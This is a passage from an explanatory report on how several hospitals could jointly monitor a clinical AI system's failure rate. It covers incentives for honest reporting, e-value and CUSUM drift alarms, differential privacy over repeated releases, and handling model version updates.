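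*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) extends the idea by designing rewards and penalties for whole datasets. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) shows that such rules can fail. In one of its three models, a participant gains by understating how much data it is willing to collect, because the others then collect more.

### Participants with different costs

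Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, allow reviewing to be more burdensome at some institutions than at others. The plan with the lowest total burden would give all the work to the institution where reviewing is least burdensome. In a group of six, that institution would bear a burden about 43% greater than if it worked alone, so it would refuse. Clinton and colleagues therefore compare their mechanism with the least burdensome plan that leaves no institution worse off than it would be working alone. The mechanism's total burden is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times that plan's, where $m$ is the number of participants, or about 2.4 times for six. Under favorable conditions it is also at most 8 times that plan's, which is a tighter limit only for groups of more than 64.

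They also prove three limits on what any mechanism can achieve:

- If honesty is the best choice whatever the others do, each participant bears at least half the burden it would bear alone.
- The same is true if joining never makes a participant worse off, whatever the others do.
- For some combinations of costs, every equilibrium of every mechanism has a total burden on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ times that of the comparison plan.

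The first two limits hardly matter for six equal institutions, because half of 4,900 is 2,450, not far above the 2,000 that each would bear under full cooperation. With 100 institutions, full cooperation would reduce each one's cost to 490, so a guarantee that didn't depend on the others' honesty would lose most of the benefit of cooperating.

### Where the theory doesn't fit hospitals

Both mechanisms assume that all participants are measuring the same average, even if their costs differ. If E does have a higher failure rate, its honest report will be far from the others and E will be punished for it. E's rate is about 57 per 10,000 away from the other five institutions' combined rate, while F's is 8 away. Since the noise variance grows with the square of the distance, E's would be about 50 times F's, even if F had hidden three failures. E could reduce its noise by reporting an ordinary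 rate, which is the lie the pool most needs to prevent.

The theory also assumes that participants mainly want an accurate estimate. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may not mind a slightly noisier one. And the threat of extra noise fails if the coordinator publishes an accurate joint rate for regulators and patients, because F can read it too.

The mechanism also does not guarantee that the published rate is right. Chen and colleagues note other equilibria in which all participants shift their data by the same amount and correct for it privately. Each participant would know the true average, but the pooled data would be wrong.

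One of their simpler results is more useful here. If participants can't fabricate data, sharing results only with those that meet their quota is enough to minimize the total burden. Audits, planted cases and logs make fabrication harder, though not impossible, so a pool could combine them with a quota. The reward should be something a hospital can't get from the published report, such as a comparison with similar hospitals or help with setting its alarm threshold.

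### Whether confidentiality and immunity raise reporting

Aviation offers the best evidence on whether people report more when they have less to fear. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, reports that by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level. Denmark changed the law in 2001 to make reporting mandatory, confidential and free from punishment. Reports from flight crews then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). We can't tell how much confidentiality contributed to the rise, since the law also made it illegal not to report. The earlier fall is better evidence because it followed a loss of confidentiality alone. Both accounts come from the authority that ran the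 system.

The American evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that many near collisions had gone unreported because people feared punishment, so the agency granted immunity starting in 1968. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports fell sharply when the immunity ended and rose about tenfold when NASA began running a later system as an intermediary. Both of Eisenbraun's claims come from testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep immunity.

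Immunity also has drawbacks. The FAA complained that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when it completed 324. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1979 the FAA limited immunity to the person who files the report, and it could still record a violation. Reporting didn't collapse. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year over the system's history, though growth in air traffic and awareness may explain part of it. NASA says it has received more than 1.4 million reports since 1976 and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

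These schemes protect individuals, and a hospital's management may respond differently. Even with immunity, staff can't report failures they never recognized. Still, a pool could follow NASA's example by choosing a coordinator that is neither the regulator nor the supplier. It could promise E help rather than a penalty if its failure rate is high, and penalize only institutions that invent reviews or alter their lists.

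## Repeating the estimate as the system changes

Even an audited estimate describes only the months in which reviewers checked the cases, and the supplier may change the model soon afterward. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be the ordinary randomness of such models.

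A model that stays the same can also get worse as patients and medical practice change. In a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, models that predicted deaths stayed useful for over a year and then gradually declined. Another study followed models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models still ranked patients well, but their probabilities no longer matched the observed rates, so a hospital would have had to reset its alarm thresholds.

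Hospitals change their own settings too. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive care unit in Bern where an AI warning system often raised alarms just after patients arrived. The hospital began withholding alarms during each patient's first hour, so any earlier count of false alarms was out of date.

### False alarms from repeated testing

Suppose the coordinator tests each month's new cases for a rise in the failure rate, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

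$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If each month's new data gets an independent test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 71% after two years. Retesting the accumulated total each month doesn't solve the problem. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that any test designed for a single use will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if repeated forever. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI graders, a common rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of no-change runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

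Confidence intervals have the same weakness, because each update is another chance to miss the true value. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) use "anytime-valid" intervals, which stay valid however often someone updates them. They extend about three standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with two for ordinary intervals. In seven trials of whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protects health workers against COVID-19, the infection rate with the vaccine was 0.98 times the rate without it. The anytime-valid interval was 0.76 to 1.27, and an ordinary one would have been 0.83 to 1.16.

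In return for wider intervals, the researchers could analyze the data at any time. By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, interim data from two of them were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit. ter Schure and colleagues advise against the wider intervals when nobody plans an update and earlier results didn't influence which studies took place.

### Betting against a claim

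An e-value measures evidence against a claim and stays valid however often anyone checks it. It works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose the supplier claims at most 5 failures per 10,000 cases, and the participants want to know if the rate is really 10. They start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each case by the probability of the result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the claimed rate:

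- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.001/0.0005, or 2.
- A clean case multiplies it by 0.999/0.9995, or about 0.9995.

If the true rate is exactly 5 per 10,000, the average multiplier is

$$0.0005 \times 2 + 0.9995 \times \frac{0.999}{0.9995} = 1$$

so the bet makes no profit on average. At a lower rate it loses. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, define an e-value as a result that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. It can therefore reach 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%. For a running bet like this one, the 5% limit covers the chance of ever reaching 20, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The coordinator can check every day and stop whenever it likes.

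The older sequential probability ratio test uses the same running ratio but also stops when it falls low enough to accept the claim.

### One bad site among six

For an institution with $x$ failures in $n$ cases, the e-value is $2^x \times (0.999/0.9995)^{n-x}$. The six institutions get these results:

| Institution | Failures / cases | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 4,000 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 / 2,500 | 0.57 |
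| C | 0 / 1,500 | 0.47 |
| D | 3 / 6,000 | 0.40 |
| E | 6 / 1,000 | 39 |
| F | 0 / 5,000 | 0.08 |
| Product of all six | 12 / 20,000 | 0.19 |
| Average of all six | | 6.8 |

E's e-value is well above 20, but the product is below 1 because the other institutions had only 6 failures in 19,000 cases. A coordinator that tested only the joint total would find no evidence against the supplier's claim.

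The coordinator can't pick out E's 39 and judge it against 20, however, because with six institutions the chance that at least one reaches 20 by luck can be as high as 30%. To keep that chance at 5%, an institution picked out as the worst of six has to reach 120, which E doesn't. If participants had decided to watch E before they saw any counts, perhaps because of a complaint, 20 would have been enough.

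The average already includes this correction, since six e-values must add up to 120 to average 20. It works best when one institution has a serious problem, while the product works best when all of them have a moderate one. If the failure rate at all six doubled to 10 per 10,000 and each found the expected number of failures, the product would be about 48 and the average about 2.

Vovk and Wang show that the average of the institutions' e-values is valid however the e-values depend on each other. The product is valid if they are independent, or if each bet remains fair given the earlier results. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) shows that the product can also include interim data, so institutions don't have to report at the same time. If a fault in the supplier's servers caused errors at all six institutions on one day, the e-values would be dependent, and the coordinator should then use the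 average. If the coordinator checks the average continuously, each institution's bet also has to stay fair given what the others have reported.

The coordinator can calculate the product from the total failures and cases it already has. For the average, each institution can mask its e-value before sending it. A high average then shows that there is a problem at some institution, without identifying E.

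### Choosing what increase to look for

E's e-value is only 39 because the bet was on a doubling of the claimed failure rate, and E's observed rate is twelve times the claimed one. A bet on 50 failures per 10,000 would have given E an e-value of about 11,000. Participants can't choose the rate after seeing the counts, but they can split the stake between rates beforehand. With half on 10 per 10,000 and half on 50 per 10,000, E's e-value would be about 5,700, and the average of all six e-values would be about 940.

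A low e-value also doesn't prove the claim. The joint rate of 6 per 10,000 is closer to 5 than to 10, so a bet on 10 loses. A bet on 6 would have ended with an e-value of about 1.2.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that monitors vaccines, got opposite results for the same vaccine when it tested for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling. Martin Kulldorff, one of the network's statisticians, then developed a version of the test called maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. Its users have to set a maximum length of surveillance in advance.

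### How long detection takes

If the true rate rises to 10 per 10,000, a bet on that rate needs about 15,500 cases to grow from 1 to 20. The six institutions would reach that number in about nine months if together they reviewed 20,000 cases a year, but C alone would need about ten years.

Past success also delays an alarm. F's bet has shrunk to 0.08, so the bet would need about 28,000 cases to reach 20 after such a rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this delay by resetting the bet to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But the 5% limit then no longer holds indefinitely, so users usually choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

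### When the guarantee fails

The bet is fair only if each new case has at most the claimed chance of failure, whatever happened before. Suppose one wrong entry in a drug table caused all six of E's failures in a single afternoon. If the protocol counted them as one event, E's e-value would be 1.2 instead of 39.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly dependence can affect a real monitor. They used one to decide when to adjust models forecasting data such as weather and electricity use. If the method's assumptions had held, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data in random order, at most 1 run in 60 raised one. The monitor's automatic response also made one forecasting error about 12 times worse. Han and Qu recommend testing the finished monitor on data without change and reporting how often it raises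 an alarm.

Later corrections to the data can also weaken a result. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which a vaccine test raises an alarm if all four reported events fell within the risk period, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If a correction moves one event outside the period, the result is much less unusual, because three or more of the four would fall inside it by chance 11% of the time. E's result is just as fragile. If reviewers withdrew one of its six failures, its e-value would drop from 39 to 19, just below the ordinary threshold.

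Silva and Maro set stricter thresholds from the start, based on the largest number of corrections they expect. They criticize projects that freeze data they know to be wrong, or restart the test as if they had used none of their false-alarm allowance.

### What monitoring projects have found

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is close to the arrangement the six institutions would need. By 2013 it included ten health plans with more than nine million members. A central office sends out code, and each plan returns a small weekly table showing how many people were vaccinated and how many had certain illnesses, by age and sex. The network used this method to find that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections. US health authorities then changed their advice for young children.

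In another case, the network nearly concluded that a newer whooping cough vaccine was riskier than the old one, although it was safer. The newer vaccine looked worse because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over time. A pool that trains its reviewers could likewise blame the AI system for failures that the reviewers used to miss.

AI monitoring is at an earlier stage. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.

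Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a federated system at two British hospital trusts. The system ran two commercial AI products on 1,462 past chest X-rays, and only summary results left each site. CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, checked whether the odds of the AI reporting each finding had doubled or halved. At the first site, the charts raised four signals, including one for more reports than expected of a mass in the center of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would produce four by luck on average, and Luis and colleagues didn't correct for the number of charts. The charts track only how often the AI reports a finding, so they can't show whether it was wrong.

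The same charts were unavailable for the second site because the platform had deleted its raw data after 30 days. In a federated system nobody else has a copy, so participants should agree in advance how long to keep their records.

Luis and colleagues also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site and rose from about 70% to 83% at the other, according to the researchers' model. The readers at the second site may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it properly, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing the correct answers.

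Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, tested whether a central monitor misses local problems. They used a model's predictions for breast scans from four sources and added artificial changes. A monitor given only the combined predictions detected 55% of the changed batches, while separate monitors with local reference data detected 86%. The separate monitors also raised false alarms on 14% of unchanged batches, compared with 7% for the central one. Two of the sources had fewer than 15 reference cases, so these figures are rough.

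*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) argues that federated training can hide such problems too. When users adapt a shared model to their own data, it may become overconfident or lose safety behavior for a few users while the average hardly changes. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that might have revealed this. Oh and Bui examined twelve sets of tests. The federated ones mostly measured system performance, while those that measured behavior closely required direct access to the model. Their ratings of the tests involve judgment and don't measure how often such failures occur.

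### Privacy over many releases

Repeated publication weakens differential privacy. If the coordinator publishes the same total twelve times with fresh noise, readers can average the releases and remove most of the noise. Under the basic rule in NIST's guidance, privacy losses add up, so twelve releases at ε = 0.5 give a combined ε of 6. One record can then make the combined results about 400 times as likely, compared with 1.6 times for a single release. To keep the combined ε at 1, each of the twelve totals would need noise with a standard deviation of 17 failures, compared with 1.4 for a single release at ε = 1.

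These figures apply if the coordinator publishes a running total every month, because a January failure then appears in all twelve releases. If each release covers only new cases, each record appears once and its privacy loss stays at 0.5. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) proves that this holds even when earlier releases influence which data arrive later, provided each release meets the strict definition of ε-differential privacy. The result can fail under a common weaker definition that allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit. A patient with failures in several months still loses privacy each time.

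Tighter formulas exist, but they help only with many small releases. OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, gives one in its lecture notes. With δ set to one in a million, twelve releases at ε = 0.5 give a total of 10.6 under this formula, which is worse than the 6 from simply adding the ε values. For 365 releases at ε = 0.1, the formula gives 11.9, while adding gives 36.5.

#### When a participant joins or leaves

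If E withdraws and the coordinator recalculates last year's total without it, the difference between the two totals reveals E's count, just as a restarted calculation would. A drop in the total from one year to the next reveals less, because chance alone can change the total by several failures. But if the total stays lower year after year, readers can estimate E's usual count.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) shows that irregular participation can reveal every participant's contribution. Suppose institutions A, B and C each have a count that stays the same for three rounds, and a different institution is absent each time. The totals are 3 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. The coordinator can work out that A's count is 2, B's is 1 and C's is 0. If a server picks participants at random from a large group and their contributions don't change, it can almost certainly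 reconstruct every contribution after about as many rounds as there are members of the group.

The solution from So and colleagues is to put participants into fixed batches that always take part together, so the server can learn at most a batch's total. In a small pool, one absence could then exclude much of the data. If D, E and F formed a batch and E missed a deadline, the pool would lose 12,000 of its 20,000 cases. It would be simpler to keep the membership fixed for a year and admit new institutions in groups of three or more.

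Changes in membership also distort comparisons. When E leaves, the joint rate falls from 6 to 3.2 per 10,000 even if the AI system hasn't changed. For a fair comparison, the coordinator needs last year's total for the remaining five, but publishing it would expose E's data. The coordinator could instead compare the rates in a secure enclave and publish only whether the result crossed the alarm threshold.

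### What to do with old data after an update

Suppose the supplier replaces the system, and the six institutions find 6 failures in their first 5,000 cases with the new version. They can restart the count, give the old version's cases less weight, or borrow information from those cases under a stated assumption.

| Approach | Failures / cases counted | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 6 / 5,000 | 12 |
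| Count old cases at half weight | 12 / 15,000 | 8 |
| Borrow, assuming versions differ by about 3 per 10,000 | 10 / 11,667 | 8.6 |
| Borrow, assuming versions differ by about 6 per 10,000 | 7 / 6,667 | 10.5 |
| Treat both versions as the same | 18 / 25,000 | 7.2 |

Restarting assumes nothing about the old version, but it leaves a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 26 per 10,000. Giving the old data half weight produces a steadier estimate, but the weight is arbitrary. The borrowing rows treat the new rate as a random draw from a distribution centered on the old rate of 6 per 10,000, with the stated difference as the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 3 per 10,000, the old data count as 4 failures in 6,667 cases. Participants should choose the assumption before the update and publish the estimate from restarting beside the one that borrows from the old data.

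Rafael-Palou and colleagues use gradual discounting in one of their monitors. It starts with reference data from all sites and slowly gives more weight to a site's own recent data. It doesn't update while it detects drift, because a decline could otherwise become part of the baseline.

The coordinator should restart the alarm's product at 1 with each version. If it carried over the old product of 0.19, it would need about 24,000 cases instead of 15,500 to detect a doubling. But each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm, or up to 20% a year with four versions. Raising the threshold from 20 to 80 would bring the yearly risk back to 5%.

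Participants can also run the new version on cases they have already reviewed. Reviewers then need to check only the outputs that changed. If a quarter of the 20,000 outputs changed, they would check 5,000. This finds new errors quickly, but the supplier may have fixed only the failures already found, and old cases don't show how staff will use the new version.

Repeating the estimate as the system changes requires knowing which version produced each output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform where every model has a label with its version, known failures and the date of its last check. Doctors can't see a model's results unless it has a label. The label also includes criteria for updates, set in advance, which the FDA asks for when a supplier wants approval for future changes.

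*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends responding to an alarm by reviewing the grader, the scoring rules and the mix of patients as well as the AI system, since any of them may have changed. It also warns against switching off a component that blocks unsafe outputs before checking that the fallback works.
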